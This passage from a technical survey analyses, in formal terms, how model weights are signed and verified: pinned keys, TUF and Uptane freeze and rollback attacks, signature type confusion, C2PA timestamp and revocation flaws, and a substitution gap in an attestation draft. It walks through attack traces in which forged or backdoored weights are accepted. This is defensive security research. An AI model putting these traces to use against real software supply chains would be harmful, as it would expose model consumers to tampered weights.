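| Certificate Transparency alone | The monitor and the log operators | Not possible |
| Auditing: browsers send certificates they have seen to the monitor | The monitor | The monitor |
| Gossip: browsers send roots they have seen to the monitor | The monitor and the log operators | The monitor |

Auditing works better than gossip because the monitor receives the certificate itself. Comparing log roots through gossip can show that an operator has presented two versions of a log, but not which certificate is missing or whether it was false.

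Chrome has adopted auditing, but it checks only a random sample of certificates from users who opt in. If the monitor checks each certificate with probability p and an attacker uses n false ones on participating users, the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1%, an attack with 100 false certificates would be detected about 63% of the time, but an attack with one false certificate on a single user would be detected only 1% of the time. If model consumers relied on sampling, an attacker who sent altered weights to one company would have the same advantage.

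Treitz's proofs took about five hours of computing time, and six of the lemmas needed some manual guidance. The proofs assume that inclusion and consistency proofs work as intended instead of modeling the tree. The ProVerif analysis covers much of what they leave out, but the two analyses use different tools, so nobody can simply combine their files. Neither includes witnesses who sign roots for a log like Sigstore's.

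### Pinning the publisher's key

C can avoid the CA by pinning P's public key, which means storing it in advance and accepting no other key for P. In the formal model, the Accept rule then requires K = pub(P) instead of a certificate. The proof no longer uses the certificate lemma, so the theorem holds without any assumption about the CA. The attack trace fails at its second event because pub(Spy) is not the pinned key.

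Getting the right key to C is difficult because an intruder on the hub could replace the key along with the weights. C could keep the key from the first download and compare later keys with it, which would protect every release except the first. C also needs a separate key for every publisher, whereas a browser can check hundreds of millions of websites with a few hundred root certificates.

Replacing a key is harder still. P can replace a key that is still secret by signing the new key with the old one. After a theft, the thief can also sign a new key with the old one, and C cannot tell which replacement is genuine. P then has to reach every consumer by some other route. If P loses the key without having arranged a replacement, consumers who insist on the pinned key will reject all of P's future releases. Pinning a key also doesn't suit Sigstore, which uses one-time keys. C can pin P's account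 name and identity provider instead, but this leaves C exposed if Fulcio is compromised.

The Update Framework (TUF), a system for securing software repositories, offers a middle ground. The repository publishes a signed list of the keys that may sign each package. It can keep the most important keys offline and require signatures from several of them for any change. C pins only TUF's root keys and learns P's current key from the list. However, as Merrill and colleagues point out, a TUF repository can show different lists to different users, so it is also open to a split view.

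Logs also depend on pinned keys. Browsers come with the public keys of the log operators they trust (seven or eight operators in the browsers Treitz examined). If a CA certified an operator's key in the usual way, the log would depend on the CAs it is supposed to expose.

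## When participants, roles or keys change

The proof that accepted weights are authentic allows any number of agents. Blanqui defines them in Isabelle as a server, a spy and one "friend" for every natural number. The theorem holds for any choice of compromised agents, but that choice stays fixed throughout a trace, and every honest agent follows the five rules. The theorem therefore does not cover an agent who is compromised partway through a trace, or an honest agent who signs something that no rule mentions.

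A researcher can count such an agent as compromised. This is safe because the spy can do anything that the agent could do with its keys, but it gives up every guarantee about that agent's own releases. Alternatively, the researcher can add a rule for the new behaviour and check that each lemma still holds.

### A converter joins the protocol

Suppose a converter Q takes P's 140 GB model and stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which shrinks it to about 35 GB. P's signature does not cover the result, so Q signs a statement that names both files by their digests:

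```
der(Q, P, n, v, d, d′)  =  Crypt priv(Q) ⟨Agent P, n, v, d, d′⟩
```

Here d is the digest of P's file and d′ the digest of Q's. The protocol needs two more rules:

6. *Convert.* If t is a trace that contains Notes Q ⟨Agent P, n, v, W⟩, and someone has sent Q the certificate cert(Q, pub(Q)), then for any file W′ and agent B, the event Says Q B ⟨W′, der(Q, P, n, v, Hash W, Hash W′), cert(Q, pub(Q))⟩ may extend t.
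7. *Accept derived.* If t is a trace that contains Says A C ⟨W′, Crypt K⁻¹ ⟨Agent P, n, v, d, d′⟩, cert(Q, K)⟩, and d′ = Hash W′, then Notes C ⟨Agent Q, Agent P, n, v, d, W′⟩ may extend t.

The old lemmas need checking only for these two cases. Neither rule sends a private key. Q's statement begins with an agent's name, as a certificate does, but a number follows where a certificate has a key. A manifest begins with a number, so nobody can mistake Q's statement for a manifest either. The original theorem therefore still holds, and a similar argument gives a new one:

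*Theorem for derived weights.* Suppose neither the CA nor Q is compromised, and C accepts W′ as Q's conversion of version v of P's model n. Then Q sent W′ with a signed claim that W′ derives from a file with digest d, and Q had accepted that file as P's version v.

If P is also uncompromised, the original theorem also proves that P released the file with digest d. However, the Convert rule doesn't require the contents of W′ to be related to the contents of that file, and even allows W′ to be empty. The theorem therefore proves that Q claimed the derivation, but not that W′ was derived from the file.

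A researcher could strengthen the rule by replacing W′ with Quantize W, where Quantize stands for the correct conversion. C's checks would stay the same, and the theorem would conclude that C has a faithful copy only because the rule now assumes that every honest converter runs the right program without error.

C could test the claim by repeating the conversion, provided the program always produces the same bits. But C would have to download the 140 GB that Q's copy was meant to save. C can avoid that download by asking a second, independent converter to repeat the work and sign the same pair of digests. If a model has passed through a fine-tuner, a merger and a quantizer, C depends on all three, even if the release records its full lineage, which the package format in *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* allows.

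### A key stolen after the release

If P belongs to the compromised set, the original theorem covers none of P's releases, including those that P signed years before anyone stole the key. To separate the two periods, the theft has to become an event. Paulson has a similar rule, named Oops, in which the spy learns a session key partway through a trace. For long-term keys, the rule could be:

8. *Steal.* If t is a trace and A is any agent, then Notes Spy (Key priv(A)) may extend t.

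Anyone who accepted P's release before the theft is safe, because the part of the trace before the theft is itself a trace, and the original theorem applies to it. A consumer who checks a signature after the theft cannot tell from the signature when it was made, and a date inside the manifest doesn't help, because a thief can sign any date.

C therefore needs a date from someone else, a timestamp authority T. The traces have no clock, so let the time be the number of events so far. Once a signature σ has appeared in the traffic, T may sign ⟨Hash σ, s⟩, where s is the current time. C accepts P's release only if it has such a stamp with s earlier than τ, the time from which P has declared its key unsafe.

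*Theorem with late theft.* Suppose the CA and T are never compromised, P is uncompromised at the start, and nobody steals P's key before τ. If C accepts W as version v of P's model n with a stamp from before τ, then P released W under that name and version.

The proof uses only the first s events of the trace. T is honest, so σ appears among them. Nobody had stolen P's key by then, so these events satisfy the assumptions of the signature lemma, and P must have made σ.

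The theorem depends on a good value for τ, which cryptography cannot supply. Suppose P stamps version 2 on 1 March, a thief copies the key on 10 May, and P notices on 1 June. If P declares the key unsafe from 1 June, C will accept anything the thief signed and had stamped between 10 May and 1 June. If P chooses 2 March to be safe, C will reject any genuine release made in April. P has to work out the date from its own server's access records, which the thief may have altered.

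C also has to trust whoever announces τ. C cannot rely on an announcement signed with the stolen key, because the thief could sign one with an earlier date and invalidate all of P's releases. The CA could announce τ, since C already trusts it, but an attacker who controls the network can block the announcement and leave C using an old list of unsafe keys.

T is the new trusted party. If T helps the thief by stamping a forgery with a date in March, every check succeeds. Sigstore's log serves as T for model signatures. In *Cryptographic Registry Provenance*, the registry that distributes a package countersigns it with the date of acceptance and publishes the period in which each of its keys was valid. Consumers can therefore check old packages after a routine key change. But the registry signs the date with the same key that the consumer is checking, so someone who stole an old registry key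 could backdate a package. The paper excludes stolen keys from its threat model.

### Version 1 after version 2

The hub can deceive C without stealing anything. Let W1 be a version with a flaw and W2 the version that fixes it, and write σ1 and σ2 for P's signatures on their manifests:

```
Says P B    ⟨W1, σ1, cert(P, pub(P))⟩
Says P B    ⟨W2, σ2, cert(P, pub(P))⟩
Says Spy C  ⟨W1, σ1, cert(P, pub(P))⟩
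Notes C     ⟨Agent P, n, 1, W1⟩
```

Authenticity holds because the theorem guarantees only that P released W1 as version 1, and P did so in the first line. The trace violates freshness because P had released version 2 before C accepted version 1.

Paulson's model deliberately lets agents respond to messages "no matter how old they are". He argues that a protocol that is safe under such loose conditions stays safe when its designer adds time limits. That argument works for authenticity but not for freshness, which fails without some extra check.

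C can remember the highest version of P's model it has accepted and refuse anything lower. This stops a *rollback*, in which C already has version 2 and an attacker tries to return it to version 1, but not a *freeze*, in which an attacker hides version 2 from C. The check also fails for a consumer with no record of earlier versions, such as a newly started server.

### Version counters and expiry dates in TUF

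The Update Framework (TUF) deals with both attacks by signing extra files, called metadata, that describe the state of a repository. *ASSURED* (2018), a paper on updating embedded devices, explains that clients fetch this metadata at regular intervals, that different roles sign different parts of it, and that all of it expires. There are four main roles:

- *Root* lists the keys that may sign for each role.
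- *Targets* lists the files in the repository and their digests.
- *Snapshot* lists the current version of the targets metadata, so that an attacker cannot combine old and new parts.
- *Timestamp* identifies the latest snapshot and expires soonest.

Each piece of metadata also has its own version number, which the role's holder increases with every change to the metadata. When P releases version 2 of the model, P signs new targets, snapshot and timestamp metadata. C starts with the timestamp and rejects it if it has expired or its version number is lower than that of the last one C saw. C then follows the chain to the snapshot, the targets and the weights.

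The expiry date puts a limit on how long a freeze can last. Suppose the timestamp metadata is valid for L hours, C's clock is at most δ hours slow, and P releases version 2 at time r. P signed the last timestamp that leads to version 1 no later than r, so that timestamp expires by r + L. C therefore rejects version 1 from

r + L + δ

onwards, even if C has never seen P's model before. With L = 24 and an accurate clock, the hub can hide a fix for a day at most. The argument assumes that the timestamp key is safe and that P stops signing timestamps for version 1 once version 2 is out.

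P has to sign a new timestamp every day, even if the model hasn't changed, so a networked computer has to hold the timestamp key. If P loses interest in the model and stops signing, C can no longer verify even the latest version. Many researchers also want version 1 of a model, for instance to reproduce an experiment, which is less common with software updates. C's verifier therefore needs a way to accept an old version that the user requests by number or digest.

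TUF also limits the harm from a stolen key, because the holders of the root keys can sign a new list of trusted keys that omits it. *Baseline functionality for security and control of commodity IoT devices* (2018) notes that TUF's successors have the same aim, including Chainiac, which spreads the roles over more parties and makes the updates public.

### Formal analyses of Uptane

Uptane adapts TUF to cars, which may contain more than a hundred small computers called electronic control units (ECUs). *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2025) surveys formal studies of Uptane and other update systems for vehicles or small devices, but none of TUF on its own. Uptane's flaws are still useful lessons for model releases because it uses TUF's roles, counters and expiry dates.

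A car that uses Uptane consults two repositories. The image repository holds the software, and the director repository specifies which software each electronic control unit (ECU) should install. A powerful ECU checks and compares the metadata from both repositories, while a weak one may check only the director's targets metadata.

In *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework*, Lorch, Larraz and colleagues (2024) tested Uptane 2.1 against eight properties and nine kinds of attacker. They first used Tamarin to find out whether an attacker on each connection could invent messages, only replay them, or do neither. They then gave these powers to the attacker in a second tool, Kind 2, which is better at reasoning about counters and dates. The analysis ran on a laptop and finished in 69 of the 72 cases. Boureanu's earlier analysis of Uptane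 2.0, *Formally Verifying the Security and Privacy of an Adopted Standard for Software-Update* (2024), used Tamarin alone. According to Lorch and colleagues, it needed servers with 400 GB of memory, and some of its proofs took more than 20 hours or never finished.

Lorch and colleagues found all five flaws that were already known and six new ones. Their freeze attack works as follows:

1. The attacker keeps sending an ECU the metadata it already has. The version number has not gone down, so the ECU accepts it.
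2. The attacker blocks the messages that tell the ECU the time. Many ECUs have no accurate clock of their own.
3. The ECU's clock stands still, the old metadata never expires, and the ECU never learns of the new software.

This attack lets the attacker make δ in the formula above as large as it likes. It requires no stolen keys, although earlier work had assumed that a freeze required several. Uptane's documents were also unclear about how an ECU should react if it cannot verify the time. One passage recommends that the main ECU continue, and another that all ECUs stop. NYU's *Uptane releases new version of its Standard* reports that version 2.0 had removed Uptane's own time server and left implementers to choose a secure source. A server that runs AI models normally has a better clock than an ECU, but C still has to trust whatever sets that clock.

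An attacker can also replay old metadata and install an old software image if the manufacturer omits two optional features, which are increasing the metadata's version number whenever the metadata changes and listing each image's version in it. The paper is inconsistent about whether the attacker has to be inside the car's network. OMS has no field for a model's version, so a verifier that relies on OMS alone can't compare model versions either.

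Lorch and colleagues also showed that an attacker who steals the director's keys can install arbitrary software on an ECU that checks only the director's metadata. These keys are easier to steal because they have to stay online. Dividing signing power between roles therefore does not protect a verifier that checks only one role's metadata.

In *A formal framework for security testing of automotive over-the-air update systems*, Kirk, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) derived attack traces from a formal model and ran them as tests against a working copy of Uptane, according to Hagen and colleagues. Uptane's defences held, but freeze attacks became possible when an implementation left out the expiry checks.

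Hagen and colleagues used ProVerif to prove that UniSUF, another update system for vehicles, prevents an attacker from restoring old software. Their model gives every participant access to the correct time and lets the attacker delay a message only for a limited period. It excludes attackers who can withhold the time indefinitely, so the proof does not rule out a freeze of the kind that Lorch and colleagues found. The proof also assumes that the car already has a trusted root certificate installed.

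### One key in two protocols

Suppose P also uses its key to warn the public about altered copies of its models. A warning gives the model's name, a severity from 1 to 10 and the digest of the bad copy. Someone uploads a backdoored copy W*, and P signs a warning with severity 9:

```
Says P B    Crypt priv(P) ⟨n, 9, Hash W*⟩
Says Spy C  ⟨W*, Crypt priv(P) ⟨n, 9, Hash W*⟩, cert(P, pub(P))⟩
Notes C     ⟨Agent P, n, 9, W*⟩
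```

P's warning has the same format as a manifest, so C reads it as a release and accepts the backdoored copy as version 9. If C rejects any version lower than the highest it has accepted, it will refuse the genuine version 3 when P releases it.

The original proof is correct, but it has no rule for warnings and implicitly assumes that P's key signs only what the rules allow. If a researcher adds a rule for warnings, the signature lemma fails in the new case, because P has signed ⟨n, 9, Hash W*⟩ without releasing W*.

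Adding a type label to each signed message repairs the lemma. P signs ⟨"release", n, v, d⟩ for a release and ⟨"warning", n, s, d⟩ for a warning, and C accepts only messages labelled "release". The two messages can never be equal because their first items differ, so the lemma still holds in the new case. In OMS, the predicate type serves as this label. Paulson writes that "a little explicitness" in a protocol can prevent such confusion with little effort.

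Labels protect a key only if every program that signs with it applies them. Suppose a login system asks P to sign a random 32-byte challenge, and P's software passes the challenge directly to the signature algorithm as if it were a digest. An attacker who runs the login server can instead send the SHA-256 digest of a false manifest that includes the label "release". When P logs in, the attacker receives a valid signature on the manifest. To prevent this, P must use a separate key for logins, and C must refuse that key for releases.

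### Signatures that fit more than one key or message

The remaining assumption concerns the signature scheme itself. In the usual symbolic model, a single equation describes verification:

```
verify(sign(m, sk), m, pk(sk)) = true
```

Here sk is the private key and pk(sk) the matching public key. The signature passes the check with that key and that message, and with no others. Standard unforgeability is weaker, and Jackson and colleagues list four things that it permits in some schemes:

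- Given a signature, an attacker can create a new key pair whose public key also fits it.
- An attacker can change some bits of a signature without making it invalid.
- Given a signature but not the message, an attacker can sign the same message with another key.
- Someone can generate a key pair for which one signature fits several messages.

They added these behaviours to Tamarin as extra equations. For the first, they introduced a function CEOgen, which takes a signature and returns a suitable new private key:

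```
verify(sign(m, sk), m, pk(CEOgen(sign(m, sk)))) = true
```

With this equation, Tamarin immediately found a known attack on the key-exchange protocol STS-MAC, in which two parties end up with the same secret key but one believes it shares the key with the attacker. The new models also revealed attacks on two protocols, WS-Security and DRKey, that researchers had proved secure with the usual equation.

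The theorem for P's release still holds under all four behaviours. Its proof requires only that a valid signature under an honest publisher's key means the publisher signed that manifest. The new key pairs belong to the attacker, and by the certificate lemma, C does not accept any of them as P's. An altered signature is still valid only for the manifest that P signed.

The theorem for P assumes that the CA certifies only correct keys, but a flaw in how certificates are issued could make that assumption false even with an honest CA. An early draft of ACME, a protocol for issuing website certificates automatically, had such a flaw. An existing signature could also verify under a second key, which would have let an attacker obtain a certificate for any domain that used Let's Encrypt, a large free CA. Analysis with the improved models found this attack automatically and confirmed the fix.

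A transparency log should record each manifest's digest as well as its signature. With ECDSA or Ed25519, two widely used schemes, a dishonest publisher can prepare a key and a signature that are valid for both a clean manifest and a backdoored one. If the log stored only signatures, a single entry would cover both, and a monitor who saw the clean manifest would have no reason to look for another. ECDSA also lets anyone change a valid signature into a different one that is valid for the same manifest, so a publisher who searches the log for its exact signatures could raise a false alarm on finding an altered copy.

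P can avoid some of this by choosing a suitable signature scheme. According to Jackson and colleagues, researchers have proved that the internet-standard version of Ed25519 rules out the first three behaviours but not the fourth. Hofmeier and colleagues have since extended this work to aggregate signatures, which compress the signatures of several parties into one.

### Assumptions, failures and repairs

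Most repairs add a party or a device that C has to trust.

| Assumption in the proof | How it fails | Repair | What C then relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only P produces versions of P's model | A converter signs a compressed copy | A rule for derived weights | The converter's honesty and competence |
| The compromised agents never change | A thief takes P's key after the release | Timestamps and revocation | The timestamp authority, whoever announces the revocation, and P's estimate of the date |
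| C may accept a release of any age | The hub replays version 1 after version 2 | Version counters and expiry dates | The timestamp key, C's clock and, for counters, C's memory |
| P's key signs only what the rules allow | C reads a signed warning as a release | Type labels, or a key for each purpose | Every program that can use P's key |
| A signature fits one key and one message | Someone finds a second key or message that fits | A stricter scheme, and logs that record the manifest's digest | The proofs about the scheme, and the people who run and check the log |

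## What formal analysis found in C2PA, and which weight-signing schemes have been analysed

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft, publishes a specification for attaching signed histories to images, video, audio and documents. Companies already use this standard, and stolen keys, unreliable dates and unsigned files also cause problems in it. The standard matters for model weights because Atlas, an Intel system for recording how models are made, uses C2PA manifests.

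A C2PA manifest has three parts (C2PA, 2025). Assertions are statements about the file, for example that someone edited it. The claim ties the assertions to the signer, and the claim signature protects the whole manifest. One required assertion, the hard binding, connects the manifest to the file cryptographically, usually through a digest. A manifest can also list earlier files as ingredients, much as converter Q's statement about a compressed model names P's original.

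Since C2PA 2.0, the signature has identified the software or device that made the claim, not a person or organisation. That suits photographs, where a viewer may want to know which camera took the picture. But a user of weights wants to know whether P released them, and a manifest that names only P's export software does not show this. P can add its name in an identity assertion, but according to C2PA's security considerations, the reliability of that name depends on a separate identity specification.

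### The five goals and the attacker

In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first formal analysis of C2PA's core protocols. They examined version 2.2 of the specification, several validators (C2PA's word for verifiers) and version 0.1 of the program that certifies products. Most of the team works at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), where researchers had already modelled TLS and two login protocols, according to UMBC's *Provenance and Authenticity Standards Assessment Working Group*.

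The team measured C2PA against five goals, two of which C2PA sets for itself.

| Goal | What it requires | Who set it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity | Validators detect any tampering with the signed claims | C2PA |
| Weak file integrity | Validators detect changes to the file outside a range that the signer has excluded | C2PA |
| Timestamp agreement | The software that made the claim and the validator have the same timestamp for it | The researchers |
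| Validator consistency | Validators with the same specification version and trust lists reach the same verdict | The researchers |
| Strong file integrity | Validators detect a change to any bit of the file | The researchers |

The formal analysis used the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer (CPSA), which works in the symbolic model with a Dolev–Yao attacker. CPSA starts from one participant's view of a protocol run, such as a validator accepting a manifest, and searches for every essentially different history that could explain it. If the claim generator recorded a different value from the one the validator accepted in any of these histories, the protocol does not guarantee that the two agree on that value.

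C2PA's own threat model describes a similar attacker, who can read every public file and manifest, use signing software as an ordinary customer, and publish to a large audience. C2PA assumes that this attacker holds no private keys, although they may try to steal them.

Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that C2PA fails all five goals. Two months earlier, UMBC Cyber Defense Lab's *Talk* (2026), which announced a talk by Golaszewski and Krawetz, gave a more favorable assessment. It reported that in the formal models, the generator and validator achieve strong agreement on the claim's assertions but not on its timestamp, and that C2PA achieves its limited goal of making assertions tamper-evident. The two assessments probably differ because the later one includes attackers who use compromised keys. As long as the keys are safe, the positive result resembles the authenticity theorem for P's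 release, and it deserves as much attention as the failures.

### A genuine timestamp from the wrong day

C2PA takes its timestamps from a protocol named RFC 3161. Let G be the claim generator, such as a camera, V the validator and T the timestamp authority. The two protocols fit together as follows:

1. G hashes the picture, writes the assertions and the claim, and signs the claim, which yields a signature σ.
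2. G sends T the digest of σ.
3. T signs that digest together with the current time s. Call the result tok(σ, s) = Crypt priv(T) ⟨Hash σ, s⟩.
4. G stores the token in the manifest next to σ.
5. V checks σ, checks that the token fits σ and carries T's signature, and displays s as the date.

The token protects σ, but nothing protects the token. G cannot include it in the signed data because σ has to exist before T can stamp it. T, for its part, stamps any digest for anyone. In the notation used for P's release, with F for the picture and the rest of its manifest, the attack is:

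```
Says G B     ⟨F, σ, tok(σ, s)⟩
Says Spy T   Hash σ
Says T Spy   tok(σ, s′)
Says Spy V   ⟨F, σ, tok(σ, s′)⟩
Notes V      ⟨F, s′⟩
```

The spy does not need a key or have to break any cryptography. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the date of a signed image in this way, and the validators displayed the new date without warning that it might not be the original.

If T is honest, the new date can only be later than the original, because T stamps only the current time, but a later date can still mislead. In C2PA's example, someone makes an important statement on video before a relevant event, and an attacker restamps the video after the event so that the statement seems to have followed it. The coalition therefore knew about the attack. It classified the attack as loss of access to provenance rather than tampering, and advised signers to consider a further signature that includes the original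 timestamp.

This flaw is in the specification. No validator can detect the replacement by examining the file, because G could have requested its timestamp at s′. C2PA never claimed timestamp agreement, but it does tell users that a trusted timestamp establishes when a file existed. That is still strictly true of the replacement, since the file did exist at s′, but users who take the date as the time of signing will be wrong.

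Golaszewski and colleagues propose that the signature cover timestamped assertions. For example, G can have T stamp the digest of the assertions at time s0, include that token in the claim, and then sign the claim. The signature covers a token that did not exist before s0, so G must have signed after s0. An ordinary token from time s1 shows that G signed before s1. An attacker can widen the interval between s0 and s1 by replacing the second token with a later one, but cannot change its start.

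For model weights, the harm from restamping depends on how the date is used. The theorem about a key stolen after the release uses the stamp only to show that σ existed before the theft. Restamping does not help the thief, because a later date can only make C reject a genuine release. With Sigstore, a later date would normally fall outside the certificate's short life, so C would again reject the release. But with a long-lived certificate, an attacker could restamp version 1 after P has released version 2, making version 1 seem newer. A verifier should not use such dates to decide which version is current.

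### Certificates that nobody checks

The attack that defeats all five goals is simpler. An attacker can keep using a key known to be compromised, because the specification does not require validators to check whether the key's certificate has been revoked.

Golaszewski and colleagues illustrate this with a Nikon Z6 III camera. Adam Horshack showed how to make the camera sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked its certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's validator still reported the signature as valid, while a second conforming validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation. Horshack got the image signed without extracting the camera's key, like the intruder on P's signing server who submits a false manifest.

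C2PA made the revocation check optional to protect privacy. It permits only the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), in which software asks the CA about a particular certificate and thereby reveals some of what the user is looking at. It forbids the older method, in which everyone downloads a list of all revoked certificates. Golaszewski and colleagues point out that the list is better for privacy because downloading it does not reveal which certificate the user cares about. Some users have already given up this privacy by verifying files through websites. *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems* (McCollum, 2026) found that these sites receive the entire uploaded file and the user's IP address.

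C2PA recommends that the signer check the certificate's revocation status when signing and store the response in the manifest. That response cannot reflect a key theft discovered later. C2PA also intends manifests to stay valid if the key is later revoked, which makes sense for signatures timestamped before the theft. But a validator needs the revocation date to distinguish those signatures from the thief's.

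C2PA's integrity goal assumes an attacker without private keys, but that is a weak reason to treat this attack as outside the goal. In discussing stolen keys, C2PA says that forgeries continue until the revocation reaches users, and it defines a valid manifest as one whose signature has not been revoked. The fault again lies mainly with the specification, because it allows validators to skip the revocation check.

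The same gap can arise when P signs weights with a certificate from an organisation's CA and C's verifier doesn't check for revocation. Sigstore's short-lived certificates largely avoid this problem. A company that loads the same few models every day can also easily download a full revocation list.

### Bytes outside the signature

A manifest stored inside a picture has to exclude some bytes from the digest, because the digest cannot cover a signature that does not exist yet. C2PA's exclusion range also lets people remove private data, such as the location, after the camera has signed.

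Google's Pixel 10 Pro puts the GPS position in that range. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the position in a photograph taken with the phone, and Proofmode Verify, a conforming validator, displayed the false location without a warning. This breaks strong file integrity but not weak file integrity, which doesn't cover excluded bytes. The claims in C2PA's specification hold on this point, but the coalition claims more in its explanatory paper, where it writes of the hard binding that "any changes to the asset will invalidate the Manifest". That amounts to strong file integrity, and it would give a reader good reason to trust the location.

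Golaszewski and colleagues propose protecting the whole file and using additional signatures for permitted deletions. P does not need this arrangement because an OMS signature is a separate file. However, OMS allows coarser exclusions. A signer can leave out whole files, and C can tell the verifier to ignore files that the manifest does not list. If C ignores an unlisted chat template, an attacker can replace it, and the theorem about P's release does not cover the template. A safe verifier would show C which files are excluded and load none of them.

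### Validators that disagree

Validators disagreed about several images, including the Nikon image. In other cases, they disagreed about whether AI had generated a picture. The UMBC Cyber Defense Lab attributes the disagreements partly to claims that do not record which version of the specification they follow, and to rules that let validators ignore malformed fields. A validator that ignores a malformed field and one that rejects it may both conform to the specification, so the specification is at fault along with the validators.

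C2PA relies on its conformance program to prevent this. According to C2PA, makers of certified products sign a legal agreement and provide evidence, and the program "guarantees interoperability across products". Golaszewski and colleagues object that certification relies largely on the makers' own reports, and that nobody examines source code. They also found no security requirements for validators. C2PA's paper describes security levels in detail, but only for the products that create manifests. C2PA did not list validator consistency among its security goals, but promising interoperability comes close to promising that consistency.

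Signed weights could have the same problem. An OMS statement records its format version, which removes one cause of disagreement between verifiers. But *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) observes that the underlying in-toto format does not require a verifier to evaluate every subject of a statement. Suppose a statement lists two weight files as subjects and an attacker has altered the second. A verifier that checks only the first file accepts the statement, while one that checks both rejects it, and both comply with the in-toto format. OMS, or any other scheme built on in-toto, has to add its own rule that verifiers must evaluate every subject.

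### Signatures that expire

Some signed media stop validating even though nobody has changed them. An image from a pilot project of Arizona's Secretary of State validated in January 2025 but failed a year later. Golaszewski and colleagues compare this with US rules requiring people to keep election records for 22 months and certain financial records for 25 months.

C2PA had described the cause and a remedy before the study appeared. Without a timestamp, a manifest becomes invalid when the signer's certificate expires. The signer can add a timestamp later, but only before that date. The failure is therefore partly due to signers who omit an optional step. The timestamp attack can also make a genuine file unverifiable. If an attacker deletes the timestamp token after the certificate has expired, nobody can repair that copy by adding a new one.

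Weights have this problem whenever P signs with an ordinary certificate and no timestamp. A researcher who wants to repeat an experiment three years later may be unable to check the model. Sigstore bundles contain a timestamp to prevent this, and a plain key avoids the problem because it has no expiry date.

C2PA does not appear to have published a reply to the study. Its explanatory paper came out in September 2025, seven months before the study, and answers older criticism. In it, C2PA defends the use of ordinary certificates as an established practice and says that it had not itself requested any independent review. Golaszewski and colleagues report that version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro incorporated some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their concerns. They advise against relying on C2PA for now in journalism,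 financial disclosure or legal evidence.

### Sigstore and in-toto

The tools for signing weights have received less formal scrutiny than C2PA. A brief search found no formal analysis of Sigstore as a whole. The proofs about Certificate Transparency cover the kind of log that Sigstore uses, but not the way Sigstore combines that log with a login, a CA and a timestamp.

Sigstore's *Threat Model* discusses the compromise of eight components, including Fulcio, Rekor, the programs that monitor their logs, the identity provider and the user's account. Each component may be honest or compromised, which gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Discussing every combination separately would be impractical, but a theorem can cover them all by stating which components must be honest for a given guarantee to hold.

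Sigstore has also been audited. Include Security's *Security Assessment of Sigstore* (2022) reports one high-risk and two low-risk categories of findings from 29 days of work in March 2022. An audit can reveal mistakes in running software that a protocol proof would miss, but it cannot show that none remain. This audit took place three years before the first stable version of the model-signing library.

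A search also found no proof of in-toto. Besides its statement format, in-toto has a system for checking a whole production process. Each participant signs a record of a step's input and output files, and a verifier compares these records with a layout, which is a signed plan of the steps. *Analysis of Software Supply Chain Security by Establishing Secure Design Properties* (2024) assessed this system against a list of design properties. It concluded that in-toto makes files and operations transparent but not the people behind them, and that it separates people and operations well but not files. Such an assessment helps designers compare systems, but it does not prove that an attacker cannot deceive the verifier.

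In an in-toto layout, every list of rules for a step ends with an implicit rule that allows all remaining files. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle* quotes in-toto's specification to point out that an attacker can add an extra file to the step if the layout lacks a final rule forbidding those files. A formal model would have to include the implicit rule, because a proof that assumed complete layouts would not apply to a project whose layout omitted the final rule. A proof about layouts would also not apply to OMS, which borrows only in-toto's statement format.

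### The draft on model lifecycle attestation

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a single scheme for everything from training data to a model's answers. It is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards and accepts such drafts from anyone. This version's stated expiry date was 2 October 2026. The draft lists threats and countermeasures but contains no formal proof.

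The draft defines a chain of signed records covering, in order, the training data, the weights, optionally a quantized copy, and the deployment (the installation that answers users). The deployment record specifies the key used to sign each answer. Every record after the first contains the digest of an earlier one, so changing a record breaks the link to it.

A verifier follows nine steps to check an answer fully. It checks the signature on each record and compares each reference with the digest of the record it points to. It also checks that the answer and the deployment record name the same weights. But no step checks that the deployment record names the same weights as the weight record it refers to.

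That omission lets a provider advertise a large model Y but run a cheaper model X, a threat the draft lists as "silent substitution". The provider signs a deployment record that contains the digest of X's weights and a reference to the weight record for Y. Each answer contains the digest of X, which matches the deployment record. The reference leads to Y's genuine record, whose signature is valid. All nine steps succeed, and the verifier concludes that the answer came from Y.

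The repair is a single check that d(deployment) = d(weight record), where d is the weights' digest in each record. A verifier that separately compares the digest with a list of known models would also detect the problem, but the draft makes that comparison optional. An attempt at an inductive proof would quickly expose the gap, because proving that an accepted answer came from the weights in the weight record requires the two digests to be equal, and no rule guarantees this. Even after the repair, a dishonest provider could put Y's digest in the record while running X, so the theorem would still need an assumption about the hardware.

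The nine steps also do not cover quantized models. When a provider deploys one, the deployment record may refer to the quantization record, but the procedure calls for a weight record at that point and has no step for checking a conversion.

The draft briefly refers to RFC 3161 for reliable dates but doesn't specify where the timestamp goes. If an implementer stores it beside the signature, as C2PA does, an attacker can replace it in the same way. The draft also recommends removing a retired answer-signing key from the public list after 30 days and keeping it only in the provider's archive. An auditor who examines an answer a year later therefore has to get the key from the provider under investigation.

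The draft's signature on full-precision weights covers the weight tensors (the model's arrays of numbers) but not the other files. A consumer who relied on it alone would have no protection against an altered tokenizer or chat template. P's manifest covers both.

### OMS, Atlas and Model Asset Guard

It is unclear whether anyone has published a proof of OMS or Atlas. P's release, like OMS, uses one signature to tie a list of digests to an identity, so the theorem for P's release comes close to the core of OMS. It is not a proof of OMS, because the five rules leave out the signature envelope, the predicate type, the log and the verifier's options. A proof of Atlas would first have to deal with the C2PA findings. For instance, if Atlas accepts ordinary C2PA timestamps, it cannot guarantee that the date on a manifest is the one its signer obtained.

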